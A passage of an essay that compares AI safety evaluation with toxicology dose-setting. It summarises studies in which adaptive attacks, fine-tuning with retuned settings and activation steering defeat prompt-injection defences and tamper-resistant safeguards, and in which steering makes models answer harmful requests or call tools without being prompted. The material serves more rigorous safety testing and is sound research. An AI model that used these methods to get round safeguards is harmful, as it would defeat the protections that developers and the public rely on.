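In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that published tests can fall far short of the worst case. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence and searching for longer, they raised the success rate above 90% for most of them. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email.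 The other two were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and both failed on at least 96% of requests.

One of those two was circuit breaking, which an automated attack defeated on every request. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, the best of five prompt attacks added only two points to the score of a model protected by a version of the same technique. The two results don't contradict each other, because the first study measured compliance and the second measured knowledge. But they give some reason to suspect that the five prompt attacks also fell far short of the worst case, so tampering's lead over prompting may be smaller than it looked.

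Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and an automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

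Successful prompts could be very rare. With one model and defence, only 0.4% of the competitors' submissions worked. At that rate, a tester trying prompts at random would need about 750 to have a 95% chance of finding one that worked.

It is also hard to know when to stop an automated search. The search in the 29 scenarios usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts, but results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers expected several fresh starts to do better. Another automated attack made almost no progress against one defence until midway through its training, and a tester who stopped it before then would have reported that the defence was robust. The attack then found a partial success and quickly improved on it.

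The study left out defences in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the scenarios, the attacks were guaranteed to fail against these defences. This guarantee is much better evidence than a failed search for a working attack, because it follows from how the system works. But it doesn't help with misuse, where the user gives the instructions.

### Fine-tuning with different settings

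*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found large shortfalls in the published tests of representation noising and TAR, two defences against fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning might seem easier to search because gradients apply directly to the weights.

The original tests of representation noising always used the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each update to the weights), the most successful of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as the undefended original.

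*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand the tests its developers considered. Those tests were 28 attacks, mostly fine-tuning with different settings. Qi and colleagues repeated three of them, again five times each, on a released TAR model. In the original tests, scores on WMDP-Bio were about 0.25 after two of these attacks, no better than guessing, and about 0.45 after the third. In the new runs, each attack produced a score above 0.60 at least once.

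Repetition matters because an attack may work only some of the time. If it works in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the weakness, while five runs have a 17% chance (0.7^5) of missing it.

The researchers also investigated why some runs failed. In the first few updates, the TAR model's gradients became enormous, which probably wrecked the model before it could recover any knowledge. The attack worked much more reliably when the researchers started with smaller updates, increased them more gradually, and reduced them again towards the end. TAR had apparently relied on exploding gradients, one of the problems Athalye and colleagues had found in image classifiers six years earlier.

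This may explain the puzzling result for TAR in the comparison by Che and colleagues, where tampering reached only 0.36. If their TAR model resembled the one Qi and colleagues attacked, the search shortfall was at least 0.24, and the low score is weak evidence of what the model knew. But the two models may have differed, since different training runs can produce quite different models.

Averaging results across attacks can hide a weakness that researchers have already found. TAR's developers reported that it failed against fine-tuning that adjusts only a small added set of weights, but these were two of the 28 attacks, and the main results gave the average. If 26 attacks score 0.25 and two score 0.60, the average is 0.275, which looks safe, but an attacker would use one of the two that work.

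Even the highest average success rate of any single attack can understate the worst case if different attacks work on different requests. Suppose one attack succeeds on ten of 20 requests and another succeeds on the other ten. Each succeeds 50% of the time, but someone who can use both succeeds on every request. The 2019 checklist therefore recommends counting a request as a failure of the defence if *any* attack succeeds on it. This rule doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because five attacks that each produced random answers to four-option questions would together count as succeeding on 76% of them.

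### A settings search for every model

*TamperBench* makes the search more systematic. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks. For eight of the attacks, software tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, using earlier results to choose later ones. The learning rate could vary by a factor of 1,000, and training could last from 16 to 1,024 updates. The reported score was the highest harm among the runs that reduced the model's general ability by no more than 10%.

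For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The attack that most often scored highest did so on only 14 of the 21 models. A tester who used only that attack would have understated the worst case for the other seven, though perhaps not by much, because several attacks had similar average scores.

The ninth attack, which changed the embeddings, took seven to eight times as many resources to run, so nobody searched for its best settings. It was comparatively mild on models with seven to eight billion weights. That could mean that these models resist embedding attacks better, or only that the attack was run with poor settings.

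A tester who searches the attack settings thoroughly can still miss the worst case if the limits on the attack are too tight. In one experiment, a defence called Booster held harmfulness to 0.07 against fine-tuning with at most 64 updates and only 2% harmful data, even though the researchers searched for the best attack settings within those limits. When they relaxed the limits, harmfulness was at least 0.82. A tester who relied on the weaker attack would have underestimated the worst case by at least 0.75.

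More data can matter too. In another experiment, increasing the number of harmful training examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Trying other training algorithms made no difference. The search had therefore levelled off for training algorithms but not for the amount of data.

Other researchers have found weaknesses by changing the kind of attack. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tests two methods that need little compute on defences built to withstand fine-tuning, and reports that success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues, for the same reason, that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of resistance to tampering.

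Who runs the test probably also matters. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of updates, while the best defences lasted only several hundred when other people attacked them. Developers have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for a successful attack on their own defence after one has failed.

### Power and positive controls in toxicology

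Toxicologists face a similar problem when a study finds no tumours, but they can often calculate how likely the study was to miss an effect. This probability depends heavily on the top dose. Suppose again that a significant result requires five tumours in a group of 50 animals, and that tumours increase in proportion to dose.

| Top dose used | True tumour rate | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
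| Maximum tolerated dose | 20% | 98% |
| Half of it | 10% | 57% |
| A quarter of it | 5% | 10% |

A laboratory that stopped at a quarter of the maximum would therefore miss this carcinogen nine times out of ten.

The alternative is to use more animals, but that is very expensive. In the 1970s, US government scientists gave a known carcinogen, 2-acetylaminofluorene, to about 24,000 mice. The experiment, known as the ED01 study, was meant to estimate the dose that gives tumours to an extra 1% of animals. A 1% risk is still 10,000 times the one-in-a-million risk that regulators often worry about.

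A power calculation assumes that the study works as intended. Laboratories can check this with a positive control, a substance already known to cause the effect. If it produces no effect, something is wrong with the test, and a negative result for another substance means little.

Benzene served as an accidental positive control for animal tests, because studies of people had already shown that it causes leukaemia. Early animal studies nevertheless found no cancer, which Melnick and colleagues attribute to too few animals, missing control groups, short studies and inadequate doses. Better studies later found that benzene causes cancer at several sites in both rats and mice. If researchers had used the early designs to test a less familiar carcinogen, they could have missed it too, and would have had no human evidence to reveal the mistake.

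Toxicologists can also miss an effect by not looking closely enough at the animals they have. In a study of benzophenone, the increase in kidney tumours among male rats became significant only after pathologists examined extra slices of kidney. Qi and colleagues found a similar problem with the testing of an earlier TAR model. It scored about 0.25 on WMDP-Bio in the standard test, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. When they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, the score rose above 0.45 without any tampering.

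### What a tester should report

A score needs a description of the search that produced it. Qi and colleagues mention a useful precedent from the certification of safes. A "TL-15" rating means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it.

For a tampering test, the equivalent is the budget in money, computing time and skilled labour, along with the kinds of attack allowed. Reporting only the number of updates can make a test sound more demanding than it was. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 updates in the *Deep Ignorance* study cost only about $200. Larger models cost more per update, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of updates needed changes with model size.

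The tester should also list the settings tried, the range of each, and the number of repeated runs. If the best learning rate was the highest one tried, the range was probably too narrow. Within a given range, 40 random combinations of settings have about a 95% chance of including one from the best 7%. But if only 1% of combinations break the defence, 40 random tries have a 67% chance of missing them all. A guided search should do better, though it is hard to know in advance by how much.

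Plotting the best score so far against the number of runs would show whether the score was still rising. For image classifiers, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends two graphs of attack success, one against the size of the permitted change and one against the effort spent searching. The second can distinguish a defence that fails after ten steps from one that lasts for 100, even if both eventually fail. Small gains late in a search are normal. If the runs are independent, the next 40 have a 50% chance of beating the best of the first 40, so the size of the gain matters more than whether there was one.

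Finally, the tester should report how well the attack worked on a model known to contain something to find. The 2019 checklist suggests deliberately building broken models for this. To test unlearning, the tester could teach a copy of the model some invented facts, apply the same safeguard to hide them, and try to get them back. The safeguard must be the same because a defence may protect a model by breaking the attack. The attacks in Che and colleagues' comparison worked on seven other unlearning methods, but that didn't show they would work on TAR.

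Suppose two testers attack the same model and get the same score.

| | Tester A | Tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Best score after tampering | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Search | 10 runs at one learning rate | 40 runs across a wide range |
| Gain from the second half of the runs | 0.03 | Less than 0.01 |
| Copies with planted facts that the attack recovered | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Tester A's attack finds hidden knowledge about 20% of the time, so if there was a 50% chance of hidden knowledge before the test, there is still about a 44% chance after the attack finds nothing. Tester B's attack has a perfect record, but at 95% confidence it could still miss up to 14% of cases, which puts the chance at about 12% or less. Both calculations assume that the planted facts are as hard to recover as the real knowledge. If recently taught facts are easier to recover than knowledge from the original training, even Tester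 B's result is too reassuring. Tester B could check this by applying the safeguard to a harmless subject the model already knew well, such as chess, and seeing whether the attack restores the original score.

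## Whether more force always produces more harm

Strength would be the easiest setting for a tester to search if the strongest setting were always the most harmful, because one run at full strength would be enough. Toxicologists rely on a similar idea when they treat a clean result at the maximum tolerated dose as evidence about every lower dose.

Treating an extreme-stress test as an upper bound assumes that the response is monotonic, meaning that harm never falls as strength rises. Let H(*c*) be the harm at strength *c*, and suppose a tester measures harm only at the highest strength, *C*. If the response is monotonic, H(*c*) ≤ H(*C*) for every strength up to *C*, so this one measurement is the maximum for the whole range. If it isn't, harm may peak at a lower strength and exceed H(*C*).

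Toxicologists often want to estimate the harm at lower doses as well as set an upper bound on it. The straight line they draw from a high-dose result down to zero can give the wrong estimate even when harm never falls as the dose rises.

### Responses that level off

Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, applied a single dose of 10, 30, 100 or 300 micrograms of the carcinogen DMBA to a small patch of each mouse's skin. Later they treated the skin with a promoter, a substance that helps tumours grow from cells a carcinogen has already altered.

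After promotion, the mice on 10 micrograms developed about a third as many tumours as those on 300. A straight line from the top dose to zero predicts a thirtieth as many, which would have understated the low-dose risk about tenfold. The researchers suspected that even the smallest dose had altered nearly every susceptible cell in the patch, so larger doses could alter few more. Alternatively, the larger doses may have killed many of the cells they altered.

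The researchers often applied the promoter months after the carcinogen, so they could also see what the carcinogen did alone. Among mice dosed at eight weeks old, none on the two lower doses had a tumour by 31 weeks, compared with a quarter to a third of those on the two higher doses. The higher doses caused ulcers, and the healing probably acted as a promoter. Here a straight line from the top dose would have overstated the early risk at 10 micrograms. Such an estimate could therefore err in either direction for the same carcinogen, depending on what happened to the skin afterwards.

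Stenbäck and colleagues limited their warning to single large doses and thought a straight line might be reasonable for repeated doses too small to be toxic. They also cited an earlier experiment in which 100 doses of 1 microgram, given twice a week, caused many more tumours than one dose of 100 micrograms, so even the total dose can be a poor predictor of tumours.

Responses can also level off because the body has a limited capacity to process a chemical. Enzymes often work at a rate close to

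rate = *V* × *c* ÷ (*K* + *c*),

where *c* is the chemical's concentration, *V* is the maximum rate, and *K* is the concentration at which the enzymes reach half that rate. When *c* is a tenth of *K*, they work at 9% of capacity. When *c* is ten times *K*, they work at 91%. A hundredfold increase in concentration has raised the rate only tenfold. If the enzymes' product causes the tumours, and tumours increase in proportion to it, a straight line from the higher concentration would understate the risk at the lower one by a factor of ten.

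Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, is the classic example of a chemical whose harm does not keep rising in step with the dose. The body converts it into a substance that damages DNA, and tumour rates in rats level off as that conversion nears its limit. Butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, raises a similar problem. Melnick and colleagues criticize a rat study that tested it at 1,000 and 8,000 parts per million, because rats process it in proportion to concentration only up to about 1,000. They recommend that no more than one dose in a study exceed the saturation level, and prefer a mouse study that used five concentrations from 6.25 to 625 parts per million.

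If harm levels off at high doses, the top dose still gives an upper bound, because it does at least as much harm as any lower one. The plateau is a problem only for someone who scales the result down to estimate the harm at lower doses. An AI evaluator can therefore treat the score from a full-strength attack as a ceiling, as long as they don't claim that an attack at half the strength would do half the harm.

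### Responses that reverse

Some chemicals have opposite effects at high and low doses. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* describes an experiment on DEHP, which makes plastics flexible. In the brains of newborn male rats, a high dose increased the activity of an enzyme that makes oestrogen. A dose 100 times lower seemed to have no effect, and a conventional study might have stopped there. The researchers also tested a dose another 37 times lower, which significantly decreased the enzyme's activity.

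The lowest group in a standard two-year study gets at least a tenth of the top dose, so a study of that design would have missed an effect at a dose 3,700 times lower than the top one. The usual safety margin might still have protected people, because dividing the apparent no-effect dose by 100 gives a limit 2.7 times lower than the dose that reduced the enzyme's activity. That would have been luck, since nobody chose the factor of 100 with reversals in mind. The experiment also measured enzyme activity, not disease.

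Ordinary biology can produce a reversal. *Human infertility*, a review of chemicals that interfere with hormones, explains that a reversal can arise when two or more monotonic responses overlap. An X-ray experiment cited by Stenbäck and colleagues is a likely example. Mice that had already received one dose were less likely to develop leukaemia if they got a second, presumably because the second dose killed more precancerous cells than it created.

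Toxicologists disagree about how common reversals are. *Toxicology*, a position paper from the German Society of Toxicology, reports that many scientists believe hormone-like chemicals have thresholds and ordinary methods of risk assessment work for them. These scientists point out that the extensive data on the hormone diethylstilbestrol fit an ordinary dose-related pattern. The paper cites Vandenberg and colleagues for the opposing view, that responses can reverse and low exposures may therefore matter. Birnbaum (2012), then director of the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, wrote in *Environmental Chemicals* that epidemiological studies suggest low doses of such chemicals may be unsafe. *Human infertility* describes a sharp split between researchers, mostly academics, who report harm at everyday exposures and industry, which doesn't find it.

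The longest-running dispute is over bisphenol A, an ingredient of some plastics. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that low doses changed the behaviour of mice while higher doses didn't. CLARITY-BPA, a large US government study that reported in 2018, gave rats one of five doses, the highest 10,000 times the lowest. Among females dosed only until weaning, mammary cancers were significantly more common at the lowest dose but not at the higher ones. The Food and Drug Administration concluded that bisphenol A had minimal effects, partly because isolated increases like this formed no pattern across doses.

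Critics object that this reasoning assumes what is in dispute, that a higher dose always does at least as much harm as a lower one. But a study that makes many comparisons can find statistically significant results by chance. If a chemical has no effect, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% cut-off have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Repeating the study at the low dose would be a better test of whether the effect is real than arguing about the shape of the dose-response curve.

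Hormesis is a different kind of reversal. *Non-Genomic Effects of Xenoestrogen Mixtures* defines it as stimulation at low doses and inhibition at high ones. The stimulation is sometimes beneficial. Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, has argued for decades that hormesis is common and that regulators should account for it. Critics reply that a change may benefit one organ but harm another, and that a dose that helps most people may hurt the most sensitive. If Calabrese is right, current limits on some chemicals are stricter than they need to be, but high-dose results still give a valid ceiling on harm.

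The table shows which inferences each shape allows.

| Response as the dose rises | Is harm greatest at the top dose? | Straight line from the top dose to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Stays low, then climbs steeply | Yes | Overstates low-dose harm |
| Climbs, then levels off | Yes | Understates it |
| Benefits at first, then harms | Yes | Overstates it |
| Climbs, then falls | No | Can understate it |

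Only the last shape defeats a ceiling taken from a single extreme test.

### Where to set the top dose

Some toxicologists want to replace the maximum tolerated dose with a lower limit, the kinetically derived maximum dose. This is roughly the highest dose the body can process efficiently. Above it, the level of the chemical in the blood is no longer proportional to the dose.

Borgert, Fuentes and Burgoon (2021), two of whom work for consulting firms, argue in *Principles of dose-setting in toxicology studies* that the main purpose of regulatory testing is to find the safe range of doses, and that effects seen only in an overwhelmed body are of little use in finding it. They also reject the idea that a larger dose can make up for a smaller group. If it could, they write, researchers could study a million people who drink 5 litres of water a day by giving 100 people 50 litres. This is a good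 argument against using high doses to estimate ordinary risk, but not against using them as an upper bound, since 50 litres of water certainly does more harm than 5.

*Recommendations on dose level selection for repeat dose toxicity studies* describes how the method was applied to the herbicide florpyrauxifen-benzyl. The herbicide caused no toxicity in a 90-day rat study at up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram per day, but above 100, the amount the rats absorbed stopped rising in proportion to the dose. The top dose in the two-year study was therefore 300. The choice of top dose can affect whether people regard a chemical as a carcinogen. In *Kinetically-derived maximal dose (KMD) indicates lack of human carcinogenicity of ethylbenzene*, Burgoon, Borgert and colleagues (2023) use the concept to argue that ethylbenzene, an industrial chemical, doesn't cause cancer in people.

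The opposing case comes mainly from Dutch scientists. Heringa, Cnubben and colleagues (2020), in *Use of the kinetically-derived maximum dose concept in selection of top doses*, argue that the lower limit makes hazards harder to assess, because new uses, accidents, misuse or failed protective equipment may expose people to higher doses than they receive now. Borgert and colleagues are unconvinced. They accept that short tests at very high doses can help doctors treat poisoning, but see no use for such doses in long studies meant to establish safety.

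Advocates of the lower limit had described a point at which the relationship between dose and blood level bends. In *The Relationship Between Internal and External Dose*, Slob, Zeilmaker and Hoogenveen (2020) object on mathematical grounds, having found no such point in standard models of saturation. Slob also worked on the paper by Heringa and colleagues.

Suppose an animal receives a constant dose, and *x* is that dose as a share of the most its body can remove. The concentration in the body settles where removal matches intake, which makes it proportional to

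*x* ÷ (1 − *x*).

At 1% of capacity, the concentration is about 1% higher than proportionality would predict. It is 11% higher at 10% of capacity, twice as high at 50%, and ten times as high at 90%. The curve bends everywhere, so the location of the "limit" depends on how large a departure from proportionality is allowed. Allowing a 10% departure puts the limit at 9% of capacity, while allowing a twofold departure puts it at 50%.

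Slob and colleagues also re-examined data on the weedkiller 2,4-D, from which other researchers had inferred a bend at about 50 milligrams per kilogram per day. On logarithmic scales, the bend disappeared and a smooth curve fitted the data well. Supporters of the method have since described the limit as a region where saturation becomes important, rather than a single point. That answers the mathematical objection, but a laboratory still has to choose one top dose from the region.

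Which process saturates also matters. When absorption saturates, as with florpyrauxifen-benzyl, a higher dose puts relatively little more of the chemical into the body, so a lower cap on the test dose may miss little. When removal saturates, the chemical builds up faster than the dose rises. The cap then excludes the doses at which harm is most likely, so someone seeking an upper bound has more reason to object to it.

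The European Chemicals Agency largely favors high doses, at least in reproductive studies. Coder (2026), in *New (But Old) Advice on Dose Level Selection for DART Studies*, reports that under the agency's June 2026 advice, companies should consider data on how the body processes a chemical but may not set doses from those data alone. The top dose must either be high enough to reveal effects on fertility without causing severe suffering or death, or be 1,000 milligrams per kilogram per day. According to Lisam's *ECHA reviews and good practices for EOGRT studies*, the agency had earlier reviewed 55 reproductive studies and found the doses too low in 20% of them.

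Coder, who works for the testing company Charles River, objects that high doses can leave too few offspring to study. FoBiG, in *ECHA's Update of the Advice on Dose Level Selection* (2026), welcomes the clear upper limit but says many questions remain open about what counts as severe suffering. Supporters of the kinetically derived maximum dose also had no agreed guidance on what data a study using it needed, as a Society of Toxicology (2021) presentation noted.

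### Steering a model too hard

Animal studies measure damage to the animal itself, but in a tampering test, damage to the model can prevent the harm being tested for, because a broken model can't give anyone useful instructions. Reversals should therefore be more common in tampering tests than in toxicology. In activation steering, for example, Bas and Novak saw traits strengthen and then fade as they raised the steering coefficient.

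In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper reversal in Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of insecure code, then averaged the differences between its activations and the original's on the same prompts. Adding this average to the original model's activations made that model answer harmful requests unrelated to code. They tested it on 313 such requests and counted an answer only if another language model judged it harmful and reasonably coherent.

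| Steering strength | Harmful and coherent answers | Share of 313 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.32% |
| 2.5 | 117 | 37.38% |
| 3 | 40 | 12.78% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

The answers' average coherence score fell from 94 out of 100 at strength 1 to 4 at strength 5, where only four of the 313 answers passed the coherence threshold. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the 0% result at strength 5 as a return to safe behaviour. A tester who tried only that strength would have reported a ceiling of 0%, which is at least 37 points too low.

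In the paper's main comparison, the figure for the same model, requests and strength of 3 is 23.32% rather than 12.78%. The researchers used separate configurations for some experiments, which may explain the difference. Either way, strength alone doesn't determine the result, so a tester may need to vary it together with other settings.

The researchers also limited how many directions the steering vector could use, then relaxed the limit. Harmful answers became more common as they allowed more directions, but levelled off at about ten directions. Allowing more directions never made harmful answers much less common, whereas increasing the vector's strength could make them far less common.

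*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) found three kinds of response to steering within one model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Yap steered five traits that affect how the model works as an agent, such as its readiness to act without asking the user, and tested each setting on the same 50 tasks. The results show how hard it is to guess a response curve's shape in advance, though these traits aren't measures of harmful compliance.

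Autonomy first rose with steering strength, then fell. At strength 2, the model made an average of 2.1 unprompted tool calls per task, compared with 0.3 without steering. Above strength 5, it made no tool calls. Steering for persistence or risk-taking suppressed behaviour at every strength.

When the model was steered to be more eager to use tools, its tool use first fell and then rose. Without steering, it used no tools in 38% of tasks. This rose to 58% at strength 2, then fell to 26% at strength 3, where the model made more than three times as many tool calls as usual, mostly web searches. With only 50 tasks, the initial drop in tool use might be chance, since in a simple comparison chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly 5% of the time. The increase between strengths 2 and 3 is much harder to attribute to chance. A tester who stopped at strength 2 because more force seemed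 counterproductive would have missed the largest effect.

Neither the size of the steering vector nor the accuracy of the method used to find it predicted which shape a trait would follow. Testers therefore can't treat strength 3 as a standard dose across vectors.

The most harmful steering strength may not carry over from one use of a model to another. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared models answering in a chat with the same models working as agents. For a vector that suppresses refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, the strength that produced half the full effect was about 17 in chat and about 6 for an agent. In all five cases that the study could score, steering affected the agent more than the chat model at one strength and less at another. In another model, the agent's measured response fell from 0.995 at strength 30 to −0.005 at strength 43, after its answers had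 stopped making sense. A tester who finds the most harmful strength in chat and uses it on an agent could therefore steer the agent far too strongly.

Harm seems to increase with force more consistently in fine-tuning, though not always. In experiments on two small open-weight models, Murphy and colleagues found that harmfulness generally seemed to rise with more training and a larger share of harmful examples. But Qi and colleagues extracted more knowledge from the TAR model by starting with smaller updates, because large ones probably damaged it badly.

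### How much ability attacks destroy

Defenders of the upper bound can reply that prompt attacks also make a model's answers worse. If a prompt attack reduces the model's competence more than tampering does, the tampered model's performance may still be a valid upper bound, even though it falls short of the model's full ability.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss of ability without having to judge dangerous answers. They took harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and made models refuse them. They then attacked the models and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original models:

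loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) ÷ original accuracy.

The calculation leaves out refusals, so it measures how good the answers are and not how often the attack works.

Some prompt attacks greatly reduced accuracy. One in which another language model rewrites the request cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics by 91%, from 94% to about 8% when it answered. Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, as did a prompt attack that uses many examples. The fine-tuning used correct answers to questions on the forbidden subject, which may have helped the model stay accurate. But Murphy and colleagues found that three of four OpenAI models kept roughly their usual scores on a broad knowledge test after fine-tuning had weakened their safeguards, while GPT-4.1-mini lost some ability.

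These results support using careful fine-tuning to estimate upper bounds on misuse. They give less support to steering, which can destroy a model's abilities as thoroughly as any prompt. Newer evidence also suggests that the best prompts now reduce the abilities of capable models very little.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 prompt attacks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of mainly biological questions. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when allowed maximum reasoning. The strongest attack reduced that model's accuracy by only 2%. On the three models with a deployed safety filter, between 92% and 100% of the exchanges this attack produced got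 past the filter.

This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which a Llama model with 405 billion weights lost about as much ability as smaller ones. Differences between the attacks may explain why. Many of the attacks Zhu and colleagues tested hide the request in a code, which more capable models are better at decoding. The most damaging attacks in the earlier study had another model rewrite the request. If the rewrite garbles a question, even a very capable model may be unable to recover what was lost.

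Prompt attacks still reduce performance more on some tasks than on others. Across all the Claude models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, a selection of the attacks caused an average loss of 40% in a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent. The study covered only one family of models, used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and included many attacks that current filters block. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of ability in a safety case.

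Suppose a model that never refused would answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions correctly. Steering removes every refusal but lowers the model's accuracy by a quarter, so it scores 60%, which is the proposed ceiling. A prompt attack gets past the refusals 90% of the time. If the attack also lowers accuracy by a third, the model scores 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.67, or about 48%, and the ceiling holds. If the model is improved so that the attack lowers its accuracy by only 2%, it scores 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.98, or about 71%, and the ceiling fails even though steering still produces a score of 60%.

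### Testing a range of strengths

Instead of assuming that more force always produces more harm, a tester can try a range of strengths and report the highest harm found at any of them. This is much easier with models than with animals. Another dose group in a standard rat study takes 100 animals and two years, while another steering strength takes one more run on the same questions.

The range of steering strengths should extend from zero to the point where the model can no longer produce coherent answers. Stopping when the score first falls is risky, because in Yap's study eagerness to use tools fell before it rose. Pinto's results suggest that the tester should also find the range separately for each steering vector and each way of using the model.

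The peak may still lie between two tested strengths. If harm can't change by more than *L* percentage points per unit of strength, and the tested strengths are *s* apart, every strength in the range is within *s*/2 of a tested one. The true peak can therefore exceed the highest result by at most *Ls*/2. In the Qwen3.5-27B experiment, harm fell by 24.6 points between strengths 2.5 and 3, so *L* is at least 49. With strengths half a unit apart, a tester could underestimate the peak by 12 points or more. It therefore makes sense to test more finely around the highest result.

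The maximum of several noisy scores tends to slightly overstate the true peak. This error is on the safe side for an upper bound, and repeating the best setting on new questions would show how large it is.

The tester also needs to check that each answer is both compliant and competent, as Cao and colleagues did in their study. Counting only refusals would make strength 5 look like a great success for the attack, because gibberish isn't a refusal. Scoring compliance and competence separately and combining the averages doesn't work either, because if half of a model's answers comply and half are competent, the share that are both could be anything from 0% to 50%.

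*TamperBench* excludes models that lose more than 10% of their general ability. This keeps broken models from affecting the result, but it could also exclude a model that loses 12% and produces more harm than any other. Reporting the highest harm both with and without the limit would show whether this had happened.

If even the best tampering setting reduces the model's ability, the tester can estimate the loss by giving the unaltered model harmless questions that are about as hard as the dangerous ones. Suppose it answers 80% of them correctly, while the best tampered version answers 60% of both the harmless and the dangerous questions. The tampering has probably damaged the model, and a prompt that takes almost no effort to write might score close to 80% on the dangerous questions. That makes 80% the safer upper bound, provided the two sets of questions are equally hard for the model.

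## Whether the same mechanism is at work under extreme stress

Extreme stress can reveal a harm that ordinary use would also cause, only more rarely, or it can cause a harm that ordinary use would not. A near-toxic dose may cause tumours through damage that never occurs at ordinary doses, and tampering may elicit dangerous answers in a way that no prompt could. A substance's mode of action is the sequence of biological events by which it produces an effect. Toxicologists' best-known dispute over high-dose testing is about whether the mode of action at the top dose is also the one that matters for people.

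### Half of all tested chemicals

By 1990, laboratories had tested 427 chemicals in both rats and mice, and more than half had caused cancer, including 212 of 350 synthetic chemicals and 37 of 77 natural ones. Ames and Gold (1990), in *Chemical carcinogenesis*, argued that the high doses themselves were largely responsible for these results.

Ames and Gold argued that a dose near the maximum an animal can tolerate often kills cells, and the survivors divide to replace them. If a dividing cell copies its DNA before repairing it, the damage can become permanent. They estimated that the by-products of normal metabolism damage the DNA of each rat cell about 100,000 times a day, and of each human cell about 10,000 times. A chemical that never touches DNA can therefore cause mutations just by making cells divide. This would explain why about 40% of rodent carcinogens don't cause mutations in the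 standard bacterial test, which Ames developed.

At low doses, few cells die beyond the usual number, so the extra division doesn't happen. Suppose the risk of cancer is proportional to DNA damage multiplied by the rate of cell division, and both are 1 in an undosed animal. If a high dose of a DNA-damaging chemical doubles the damage and makes cells divide five times as fast, the risk is 2 × 5 = 10, an increase of 9. A hundredth of that dose adds 0.01 to the damage and doesn't change the rate of division, so the risk increases by only 0.01. A dose 100 times smaller therefore adds 900 times less risk. If the chemical doesn't damage DNA but still speeds up division at the high dose, the increase is 4 at the high dose and zero at the low one.

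Data from animal studies gave this account some support. In 344 tests, more of the results were compatible with tumours rising with the square of the dose than with a straight line. In another set of 52 tests, halving the top dose would have made researchers miss more than two-thirds of the carcinogenic effects. The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group of 50 animals has much less power to detect an effect at half the dose, even when tumours follow a straight line. Ames and Gold also acknowledged that few experiments had measured cell division.

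They accepted that the tests reveal hazards. They thought it prudent to assume that a chemical that causes cancer in rats and mice at the maximum tolerated dose may well do so in people at similar doses. But they objected to using the result to estimate risks at doses often hundreds of thousands of times lower.

A decade later, the count had reached 590 chemicals, of which 59% were positive, and the rate was almost the same for natural and synthetic ones. Ames and Gold (2000), in *Paracelsus to parascience*, calculated that the known rodent carcinogens in one cup of coffee weigh about as much as those in a year's worth of synthetic pesticide residues. They concluded that people should rethink how they use high-dose tests to judge everyday risks, not that coffee is dangerous.

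### Were the chemicals a fair sample?

One reply is that scientists tend to test chemicals they already suspect. *The carcinogenesis bioassay in perspective* (Fung, Barrett and Huff, 1995) sorted 400 chemicals tested by US government programmes by the reason for testing them. Of the 267 chosen on suspicion, 68% were positive, compared with about 20% of the 133 chosen only because industry made large amounts of them or many people came into contact with them. Only 7% of that second group caused cancer in both species.

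The 133 chemicals matter most here because the animals received them at the maximum tolerated dose too. If near-toxic doses were usually enough to cause cancer, far more than a fifth of these chemicals would have done so. Fung and colleagues predicted that fewer than 5% to 10% of the 75,000 chemicals in commercial use would cause cancer in people.

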